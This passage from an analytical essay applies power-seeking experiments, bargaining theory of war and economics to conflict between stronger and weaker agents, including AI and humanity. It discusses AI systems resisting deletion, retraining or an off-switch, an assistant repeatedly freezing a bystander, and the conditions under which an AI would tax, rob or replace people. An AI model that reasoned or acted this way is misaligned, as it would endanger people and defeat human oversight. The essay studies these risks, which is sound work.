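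For far-sighted agents it made things worse, because the maze has a dead-end corridor in the upper right. If H is inside and A reaches the mouth, H cannot leave. H had little power in the two cells where A was close enough to trap it, and A had the most power in those same positions. A's rewards depend on where both agents stand, so being able to hold H in place probably gave A more control over which pair of positions came about.

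A can benefit from being able to trap H in the corridor without actually doing it. To keep H in, A has to stay in the corridor's mouth, so it cannot go anywhere else either. In reply to a reader, Harris pointed out that A preferred keeping its own options open to shutting H in, but valued being able to shut H in. The advantage appeared rather abruptly, somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9, which surprised him and Suo. Below that, being near the mouth did not visibly increase A's power.

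So the stronger agent was largely indifferent to the weaker one until it had a physical way to control it and enough patience to do so. Then it gained from the weaker agent's confinement, though its goals hadn't changed. This is the best evidence in the series that seeking power can turn into seeking power over someone, but it comes from one corridor in one maze.

### What H never gets to do

H cannot learn from being trapped. It can't hurry out of the corridor when A approaches, offer A something for free passage, or block A in return. Its low power therefore comes partly from A's actions and partly from its own inability to adjust, and the formula does not separate the two.

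Jacob Stavrianos, working with Alex Turner, had defined power differently in 2021, as the most a player could get, averaged over its possible goals, if everyone else went on playing as they do now. In a game where two players each show heads or tails, suppose A gets 1 if the coins match and H gets 1 if they don't. H always shows heads, and A has noticed and shows heads too. By Harris and Suo's measure H has no power, because its habit always loses. By Stavrianos's it has a power of 1, because it could win by switching to tails. A also has a power of 1, so their combined power is 2, although the total reward is only 1.

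Stavrianos proved that this surplus disappears when everyone plays well. If the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their power adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only when each is making the best reply to the others. In the coin game both should show heads half the time, and then each has a power of 1/2. Part of a player's power in such a game consists of chances to exploit the others' mistakes, and those chances disappear when the others play better. The proof covers only games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, and Harris and Suo's agents were not playing that kind of game.

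The experiments measured how useful each position would be on average over random goals, not whether agents with particular goals go after power. Harris therefore went too far in calling the series "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". Assigning a random reward to every pair of positions is also an odd way to model what anyone wants, and Harris and Suo themselves noted that real rewards are sparser. They described their results as existence proofs from a small handful of anecdotal examples, out of hundreds of experiments. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, published the code in October 2022 so that others could reproduce every figure and try other mazes.

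### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a stronger agent that helps another agent. Its simulated world, Disempower-Grid, is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, an assistant trained to help the user, and a bystander. The assistant gives no weight to the bystander, so the assistant and the bystander are unaligned in the same way as A and H.

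The experiments measured an agent's control by its empowerment, which is how much knowing its actions helps you predict where it will be a few steps later. If four equally likely moves lead to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block all four moves, empowerment is zero. The bystander counted as disempowered if its empowerment over a whole run was lower than it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random.

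Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They trained two versions of the assistant, one that maximised the user's empowerment and one that inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
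|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these rates don't support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that disempowerment is a general phenomenon. They count any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were good as often as bad would score about 50%. Five of the eight rates are near that, between 43% and 61%. In the cases with rates of 27% and 31%, the bystander usually did no worse than it would have beside a random assistant. Only the remaining rate, 96%, is far above what indifference alone might produce.

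One version of the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time, and it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The other version had the same ability but mostly left the bystander alone, perhaps because its training score was already based on the assumption that the bystander would move at random. The harm therefore depended on the assistant's objective as well as its abilities.

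More ability didn't always mean more harm, either. For the assistant that maximised empowerment, being able to move any box instead of only adjacent ones cut the rate from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues think it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. An assistant that could only push sometimes shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and ended up standing on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Such neglect can be as bad as an attack for a weaker party that already depends on help.

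In a separate set of 110 layouts, the assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. When Yang and colleagues trained it on the sum of both agents' empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached its goals less often.

### Two pendulums and a tendon

The bystander follows a fixed plan, as H did. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let both sides respond. They simulated two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. An agent at each hinge applies a turning force and tries to maximise its own empowerment, here its control over its own pendulum's angle. A pendulum balanced upright will swing either way at a small push, so both agents try to get theirs upright. Each agent estimates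 its control by assuming that the other is making its best reply, but chooses its next move as if the other were applying no force.

When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright, hold it there and restrain the weaker one through the tendon. When their strengths were closer, both could sometimes get their pendulums upright together. Each then had a lot of control, but generally less than a dominant agent had, so the stronger one stood to gain from a wide gap in strength. Neither agent's goal involved the other, but the weaker one still ended up held down because the tendon tied their movements together.

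Shah and colleagues also ran a version in which the right agent worked to increase the left agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then got upright in many cases where its agent was too weak to do this alone. The stronger the right agent was, the weaker the left agent could be and still succeed.

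## When unequal parties fight and when they settle

Unlike the agents in the mazes, states can make each other offers, which makes their wars hard to explain. War kills people and ruins land, so two states could both do better by agreeing beforehand on roughly the division they expect the war to produce and sharing what the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements. He argued that a good explanation has to show why the two sides missed a deal they would both have preferred, as well as why war looked attractive to somebody.

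### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B both want a pot worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes whatever is left after the war has destroyed a share *d*. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both therefore do at least as well by settling whenever A's share lies between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is always *d*, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting. (Fearon subtracted a separate cost from each side's winnings. The version with a destroyed share is the one in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*.)

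| A's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | What A can get in a deal | What B can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.04 to 0.24 |

Inequality alone doesn't cause war here. When A is nearly certain to win, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is just as wide, but it shifts in A's favor. B's share then depends on how they bargain. If A can make a demand that B must either accept or fight over, A takes 96% of the pot and leaves B 4%. If B makes the final offer, it keeps 24%.

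A strong side has a reason to threaten war only when it holds less than it would get, on average, by fighting. If war destroys 20% of the pot and A has a 95% chance of winning, fighting would bring A 76% of the original pot on average. A therefore gains nothing by attacking if it already has 80%, but it will demand more if it has half. The two sides can't both prefer war to what they have now, because war would leave less to share.

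Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne. Fearon thought the two sides could usually get round this by making payments or taking turns, and he mentions that Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell points out that a lottery with the same odds as the war would always be better for both sides than fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to hand over the prize.

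### Hidden strength

The two sides may disagree about *p*. Suppose A correctly puts its chance of winning at 95% and won't take less than 0.76. If B overestimates its own chance at 25%, it insists on at least 0.20, and they can still agree. If B puts it at 35%, it insists on at least 0.28, and the two demands add up to more than the pot. The losses from war therefore make a settlement possible despite some overconfidence, but only up to a limit.

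Sharing information is difficult because each side gets a better deal by looking strong, which gives the other little reason to believe what it hears. Revealing real evidence can also be dangerous. In Fearon's example, Japan could not have explained to Russia in 1904 how it planned to win without making its victory less likely.

War can then be a reasonable gamble. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is as weak as it looks, with a 5% chance of winning a war, and a 30% chance that B is strong, with hidden forces that give it a 25% chance of winning. A weak B would settle for 0.04 and a strong B for 0.20. If A demands 0.80, it gets 0.80 for certain. If it demands 0.96, a weak B gives in and a strong B fights, and A averages about 0.85. So A demands 0.96 and runs a 30% risk of war. A strong B can't convince A by announcing its forces, because a weak B would make the same announcement.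 A strong B could prove its strength by doing something a weak B wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its troops, but such actions are convincing largely because they might start a war.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's article, compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, nobody with A's information could have known whether its demand would lead to war.

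A weak party may also fight a war it expects to lose, to show later opponents that it is hard to subdue. Fearon gives the Finns and the Chechens as examples. A strong party can have the same motive, as Athens did at Melos.

Fearon saw a weakness in his own account. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders who met unexpected resistance should have concluded that their opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case in which a leader did so, although leaders often changed their minds about how willing an opponent was to fight. He suspected that honest mistakes about complicated evidence might matter more than secrets. Hidden strength also explains long wars poorly, since after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do.

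### Deals that one side would break

In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Fearon imagined two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can safely turn around. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate later. The human and the machine in Saklakov's game are in a similar position.

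First-strike advantages have to be fairly large to rule out peace altogether. With *d* at 0.2 and two evenly matched sides, peace is ruled out when the side that attacks first has more than a 62.5% chance of winning, because each side would then need more than half the pot to accept peace. Fearon thought that such advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of safe deals.

He considered preventive war more important. This is an attack by a declining party on a rising one before the balance changes. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but tomorrow A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.95 and stay there. B weighs everything after today *w* times as heavily as today. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 today and 0.4 afterwards. If it waits, the most that A can offer today is the whole pot, and from tomorrow A will leave it only 0.04. B fights if

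0.4 + 0.4*w* > 1 + 0.04*w*

When *w* is above about 1.67, B attacks even though A has offered it everything today. For an agent with discount factor γ, the whole future weighs γ/(1 − γ) times as much as the present, so any γ above about 0.63 is enough.

Suppose A and B both weigh the future three times as heavily as the present. If they fight now, each can expect 1.6 in total. If A instead gave B the whole pot today and a quarter of it from then on, B would get 1.75 and A would get 2.25. Both would prefer this to fighting, but B knows that from tomorrow A could take 96%. B therefore has reason to fight now, even if it doesn't think that A is malicious or will ever attack. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later.

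A, meanwhile, wants to gain time. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that the standard models predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow, though it says some real wars contradict this. An unaligned agent that expects to become much stronger therefore has a good reason to be agreeable now, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act later.

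The figure of 1.67 depends on the assumption that A gets the whole benefit of avoiding war tomorrow. In Powell's version the declining side makes the offers, so B would keep 0.24 and would fight only if it weighed the future more than 3.75 times as heavily as the present. Even a very patient B would then accept a small rise in A's chance of winning. With *d* at 0.2, B attacks only if that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points, and here it rises by 45.

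A can also avoid the war by limiting its own growth, so that B doesn't have to trust it. If A's chance of winning could never rise above 0.75, B could count on at least 0.20 later, which is enough to keep the peace when the future weighs three times as much as the present. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proved that shifts in power never lead to war in his model if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power as well as the prize. States do this when they sign arms treaties or pull troops back from a border. He also found that third parties and domestic politics can make such bargains not worth making.

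### Losing a little at a time

Sometimes the prize is itself a source of power, as land often is, so each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that the weaker side still doesn't fight at once, provided that a small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger side takes the prize piece by piece, each piece just small enough that the weaker side would rather lose it than fight.

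Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, B's discount factor is 0.9, and a war would do B as much damage as giving up all the land for two rounds. A can then take about 2% of the land in each round. Once B has very little left, it would rather surrender the rest, or "go out of business" in Fearon's phrase, than fight a nearly hopeless war.

If land has little effect on the odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal, the transfers of land stop at a stable division. If it has a large effect, the side that starts ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the land.

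War becomes possible when power shifts suddenly, for example when a small piece of land that changes hands includes the only mountain pass. In Fearon's version, even a small jump can be enough if both sides are very patient. Powell assumed that war permanently destroys a fixed share, *d*, of the prize, and calculated that the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in the running example. Slow change is therefore less likely to lead to war, but the weaker side may still lose everything.

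### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. They wouldn't need a government of their own, since they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing states. Goldstein thinks hidden information and commitment problems would both be unusually severe.

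People would find it hard to estimate *p*. Multiple-choice test scores don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, there has never been such a war to learn from, and some human weapons, such as germs, wouldn't harm software. Goldstein admits that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and so still agree on them. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and he expects some people to be unable to imagine an AI as a real opponent. Those people would in effect put their own chance of winning at 100%. With *d* at 0.2, they would reject any share below 80%, so a deal would be possible only if the AI put its own chance at 25% or less.

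He also expects fast power shifts, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. His evidence for sudden gains is that scores on some tests jumped as models were trained with more computing power. But if, as he argues, scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to the odds of war, a jump in scores need not mean a jump in power.

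Some of the disputes would be about power itself. An AI that gives humans an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who let an AI improve itself become relatively weaker. On self-improvement, Goldstein writes that "no obvious compromise is possible", because even a limited right to improve shifts some power to the AI. This seems too pessimistic, since bargainers in Fearon's model can avoid war when the shift is limited, and a cap of 0.75 was enough to prevent war in the running example. An off-switch is harder to divide, since it either works or it doesn't, but people can promise to use it rarely, as they could with Saklakov's agent.

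His third worry is that a war, once it started, would have no natural limits. He compares the choice between limited and total war to a game with these payoffs, in which the first number in each cell is yours:

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Restraint is worthwhile only if you think the other side is at least 50% likely to show it too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points help enemies restrain themselves. These are conspicuous places to stop, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many of them depend on the two sides being alike, as when each side spares the other's cities so that its own will be spared. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may stand inside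 human cities.

Fearon thought it far-fetched that a few states would fail to coordinate in a game like this, because they could talk. AIs and humans can talk too, but in Goldstein's table each side gains from the other's restraint, whatever it plans to do itself, so even a side planning total war would promise a limited one.

### His remedies

Goldstein recommends reducing hidden information through better tests of military ability, war games, research into the inner workings of AI systems, and systems that reason more like people. Better tests would reduce the number of wars that start because the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. But they wouldn't stop preventive wars, which can happen even when both sides know exactly how fast one of them is rising. A test showing that one side was about to gain power suddenly could even lead the other to attack first.

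Goldstein would limit the growth of AI capabilities and rule out recursive self-improvement to guard against power shifts. The bargaining models support this proposal best, since a cap works even if nobody trusts the AI's intentions. But someone has to measure the capabilities and enforce the cap, and Goldstein himself says measuring them is difficult. A company or country that holds back its own systems may also fall behind others that don't.

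He suggests creating focal points by separating civilian from military AIs, publishing a price list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers, and giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. The two sides could then argue about a border instead of everything at once. But the territory would also give AIs more power, which could make their next demand harder to refuse. People would have to be confident that it would not change the odds of winning a war by much.

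Some of his other proposals work against each other. He would give AIs different designs to make it hard for them to act together, but he would also like them to have democratic institutions, because democracies seldom fight each other. A divided population of AIs would be a weaker enemy, but no one could make a binding deal on its behalf. He also hopes that trade, backed by property and contract rights for AIs, would give both sides more to lose from fighting.

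### Binding oneself in advance

All these commitment problems would disappear if the rising side could guarantee its future behavior. This is hard for states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If the rivals were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them, a credible promise would be difficult, though perhaps possible with great effort and technical breakthroughs. Restraint is more promising when the rivals are unsure, because it may then keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack.

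Advanced AIs might have better ways to bind themselves. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni suggests that an AI could be trained to keep a commitment, or could hand its decisions to a successor built to keep one. He adds that others could check the commitment with tools for reading the AI's inner workings. In the running example, A could build a successor that always leaves B a quarter of the pot. B would then have no reason to attack, and A would be better off too.

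In DiGiovanni's model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, first prepare to bargain over a resource and then bargain. In the first phase, each can bind itself to a program, a procedure that determines its demands and what it will do if those demands fail. Each can also gather information, prepare better commitments, or bind itself only partly for now. Bargaining begins once each knows the other's program. They either reach compatible demands and split the resource, or lock in incompatible demands and do what their programs prescribe, which may be to fight.

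A program can depend on the other side's program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. They can share equally if Bob also insists on half, but they fight if he has committed to taking at least 70%. With even odds and *d* at 0.2, each then expects 0.4, less than the 0.5 each could have had by sharing equally.

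Firm commitments can therefore cause a war that weaker promises would have avoided. If Bob is the first to commit to 0.6 and Alice finds out, she does no worse by accepting 0.4 than by fighting, so each has a reason to commit early. If both commit before hearing from the other, neither can back down. Alice might refuse to receive news of Bob's commitments, to show him that he can't gain by rushing. But Bob might do the same, and DiGiovanni calls this risky. He doesn't assume that they will reach an equilibrium, in which each makes the best reply to the other, because they may guess wrongly about each other's commitments.

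The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, where credibility depends on who has to be convinced. Two AIs may be able to check each other's programs in ways that humans cannot, so a promise that satisfies another AI may give us no assurance. The rising side also has a reason to bind itself only while the other side can still hurt it. In the running example, if A bound itself after the shift, it would be giving away 21% of the pot for nothing.

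### When the stronger side can hardly lose

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power. He excludes dramatically stronger systems because models of strategic conflict have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills". He argues that the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. His paper therefore gives no reason to expect a vastly stronger AI to bargain with us.

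We can still put his limit into the formula. A's chance of winning approaches 1, and the share destroyed approaches 0.

| A's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | What B can keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 4% to 24% |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.08% to 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1% to 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | Nothing |

In the second row, B would lose almost every fight but could still keep a fifth of the pot, because A would rather give up that much than see it destroyed. B's only real bargaining power is the damage a war would do, and if A bargains well, it may concede very little even for that. In the third row, B has lost this bargaining power too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI could reduce the resources needed for some coercion if its ability to attack computer systems grows faster than the ability to defend them. In the bargaining model, that would mean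 a smaller *d*.

A saves at most *d* by making a deal instead of fighting. When *d* is tiny, almost any cost of keeping the peace, including that of watching B, can outweigh this saving. Powell showed that a state may attack a rival it could deter indefinitely, because deterrence is expensive. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war.

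But A, the stronger side, may also leave B alone. Fearon measured the losses from war relative to what the winner would gain, so a war over something nearly worthless counts as a large loss even if it does little damage. People leave most ant-hills alone because they have nothing to gain from attacking them. Or B may submit, like the islands that paid tribute to Athens. We can't use the formula to predict which of these will happen, because it doesn't include what A could do with B's land or labour.

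A vastly stronger AI could also affect bargaining before it exists. If A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0.95, B can expect nothing later, and it attacks today if the future weighs more than 1.5 times as much as the present. This threshold is only a little below the 1.67 for a rise to 0.95, because B could expect only 4% of the pot later in that case.

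## Trade with, tax, take from or replace the weaker party

A party too weak to do much damage may still have something to sell. If its work is worth more to the stronger party than conquest would be, the stronger party has a selfish reason to leave it alive and working. Economists argue that people gain from trading even with those who are worse than they are at everything. This idea, called comparative advantage, goes back to the English economist David Ricardo.

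Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours for 30 hot dogs | Hours for 30 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 18 | 8 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 30 | 20 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. So Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Both get the food they wanted with less work. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog would leave both better off.

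Two parties who trade are better off than they would be alone, but this matters only if each can choose not to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this point with Ricardo's example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but the Portuguese would get only what he chose to give them. Comparative advantage doesn't apply to horses either, because they never agreed to work for hay and could not leave.

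Yudkowsky uses horses to illustrate another assumption, that the workers survive whatever they earn. Once cars arrived, a horse's work could be worth less than the hay it ate, and its owner might do better to sell it to a glue factory. He adds that, to Europeans, the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

### When taking beats trading

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. The AI is therefore better off trading than not trading, but it would be much better off having the person's energy, since it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the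 person used to make one.

Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day and the world will last one day. According to the post, the AI would try to seize the energy even if it had only one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose by trying. A day's trade saves it 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, and a successful seizure brings it a million joules, enough for 50,000. If the AI would lose only the day's trade by failing, it needs better than one chance in 1,000. That threshold is still very low, and only a heavy penalty for failure would raise it much.

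Countries seldom face such a temptation. According to the post, hardly any nation is better than another at everything, and most of a nation's value is in its infrastructure and people, which an invader would have to rebuild or win over. An AI that only wanted the energy would have less to lose by wrecking the rest.

### Thompson's paperclip maker

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave people something even if it gives no weight to their welfare. In his example, an AI tries to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

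In the mildest case, people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the AI's electricity. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they would punish, and the AI foresees this and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing, they would let the theft pass, so the AI steals, however much the penalty would have hurt it.

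Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory, and it gets less from then on. It may therefore prefer to take a moderate share in each period. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". This restrains the AI only if some rival takes less, and Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might collude instead.

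If they do, or if one AI has no serious rivals, people are trapped. Here Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls a territory and expects to stay, which gives him what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. He takes only a regular share as tax, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce.

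Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* what it can take in each later period from people who have mostly given up producing, and *T* the tax it could collect in every period. With a discount factor δ, taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 5. If the AI steals, it gets 60 more than it would by taxing in the first period and 35 less in every later one, so it prefers to tax if δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to prefer taxing, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It might also bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would feel safe producing more.

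Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would feed, heal and educate slaves if that raised their output, and Thompson counts this incentive as protection against gratuitous cruelty. The incentive would not protect anyone whose output was worth less than their upkeep, which is what happened to the horses.

In the bleakest situation the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future tax income to protect. Thompson adapts a model by the economist Peter Leeson of banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. People keep so little in store that robbing them isn't worth the trouble. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay first, and people then produce it. If the zinc is worth *E* to the AI after payment, it could earn *I* by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor for the delay, it pays in advance when

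β ≥ *I*/*E*

If *E* is 20 and *I* is 12, β must be at least 0.6. People keep their side of the deal because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

This result depends on a change in the payoffs. In the models with flight and taxes, Thompson assumes that robbing people who have mostly stopped producing still brings the AI more than honest trade would, but in the credit model he assumes the opposite. Under the earlier assumption, the AI would take the little there was. His AI can also steal, trade or walk away, but it can't threaten or hurt people to make them dig. The post on horses argues that an AI able to take whatever it wanted could probably also force people to produce it.

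### When the land is worth more than the tax

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, can't flee, and face an AI that is too impatient to tax them. But all four models assume that people's territory produces value only if people work there. They exclude the possibility that the AI removes the people and runs the mines itself, or covers the farmland with solar panels.

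Let *R* be the replacement value, which is what the stronger party would earn in each period by using the weaker party's land, matter or energy in another way. Thompson's model has no such option, so the calculation that follows is an addition to it and not one of his results. An AI that takes everything now and earns *R* in every later period gets *S* + δ*R*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good only if

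*T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*R*

For a very patient agent, δ is close to 1, so the windfall *S* hardly matters and taxing is best only if *T* exceeds *R*. The table gives the total value of each policy, with *S*, *T* and *s* defined as before.

| Discount factor δ | Tax | Steal | Replace, if *R* = 20 | Replace, if *R* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 145 | 280 | 640 |
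| 0.99 | 4,000 | 595 | 2,080 | 6,040 |

When *R* is 20, patience protects people, much as Thompson expects. When *R* is 60, the AI does best to replace them however patient it is, and its gain from doing so grows with its patience. The cost of removing people might stop it, but at a discount factor of 0.99 that cost would have to exceed 2,040, or 51 periods' worth of tax.

People's other defences also fail when *R* is greater than *T*. If they flee, they leave the land behind, which suits the AI. If they refuse to work until the AI pays them, they withhold labour that is worth less to it than the space they take up.

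Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would want people's zinc, because it could then spend its own attention on something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines. That is a reason to think *T* is greater than zero, but not that *T* is greater than *R*. In the example with the cat videos, a day's trade was worth 1,000 joules to the AI and the person's energy was worth a million. Better technology would probably widen this gap, because it lets the stronger party do more with the same land and energy, while the tax can never be more than people produce.

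*R* can also be low. A fishing village on a bare rock may occupy nothing that a much stronger neighbour can use, in which case it is safe even if it pays little or no tax.

### Property and contracts for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to change the law so that humans and AIs have more to gain from peace. They start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals only partly match the company's, the company has a reason to delete or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, and can expect the government to side with the company. Each side therefore has a motive to disable the other permanently. In their payoff table, the first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

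| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The obvious remedies don't work. Threatening the AI with punishment adds nothing if it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted benefits the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that people will keep respecting it. If the two sides signed a contract not to destroy each other, a breach might leave no court to enforce it.

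Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their example, each deal is worth only 3 to each side, while attacking could gain either side 5,000. But an attack ends all future deals, and after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than it could have by attacking.

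They leave out discounting, and wrongly write that including it would in general only raise the number of deals required. With a discount factor δ per deal, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above about 0.9994. An AI that makes a thousand deals a year could meet that condition while valuing next year little more than half as much as this one, but an AI that makes one deal a year would have to value next year almost as much as this one.

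A more serious problem is that the 5,000 is fixed. The total value of trade grows with every deal, but the winner of a war seems to earn nothing more from what it has seized. If those resources brought it 4 in every later round, trade at 3 a round would never catch up. These later earnings are replacement value, which the rights don't lower.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, both sides may attack out of fear, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If the deals are worth 5,001 in total, a player should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure the other will too. If they are worth 10,000, being about 17% sure is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AIs these rights early, while people could still exploit them freely, because giving up that profit would show that people meant to trade.

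Their plan also requires human work to stay valuable. They imagine a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant who needs a full hour and charges $300, because her own half-hour is worth $500. An AI can copy itself, so it may never run short of time, but it could run short of computer chips or energy. People don't need chips to live, and an AI that lacked them might pay people well to look after its servers. But people do need energy, and an AI that lacked it would do best, as Salib and Goldstein put it, to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". So *R* depends on whether the AI is short of something people need to live.

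They argue that a more capable AI gains more by leaving lesser tasks to people, because it has better uses for its resources. That holds only while people are cheaper than any machine the AI could build for those tasks. They accept that an AI would have no reason to trade if it could defeat people while losing almost nothing, or if it needed nothing from them. They write that if the first AIs considered for rights are that strong, people will die whether or not the AIs get rights.

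The rights might even help a weaker AI become that strong, since it could save money and spend it on weapons, influence or its own improvement. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve or copy themselves without human oversight, and would deny them full privacy rights. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, which would hurt the AIs more than it hurt people. In the bargaining model of war, this would increase the share destroyed by fighting, so the weaker side could demand more.

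Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings are cited as evidence that trade keeps the peace, but they involve people who need much the same things to live and can do much the same work. We can therefore learn little from them about a party that could do without the other altogether.

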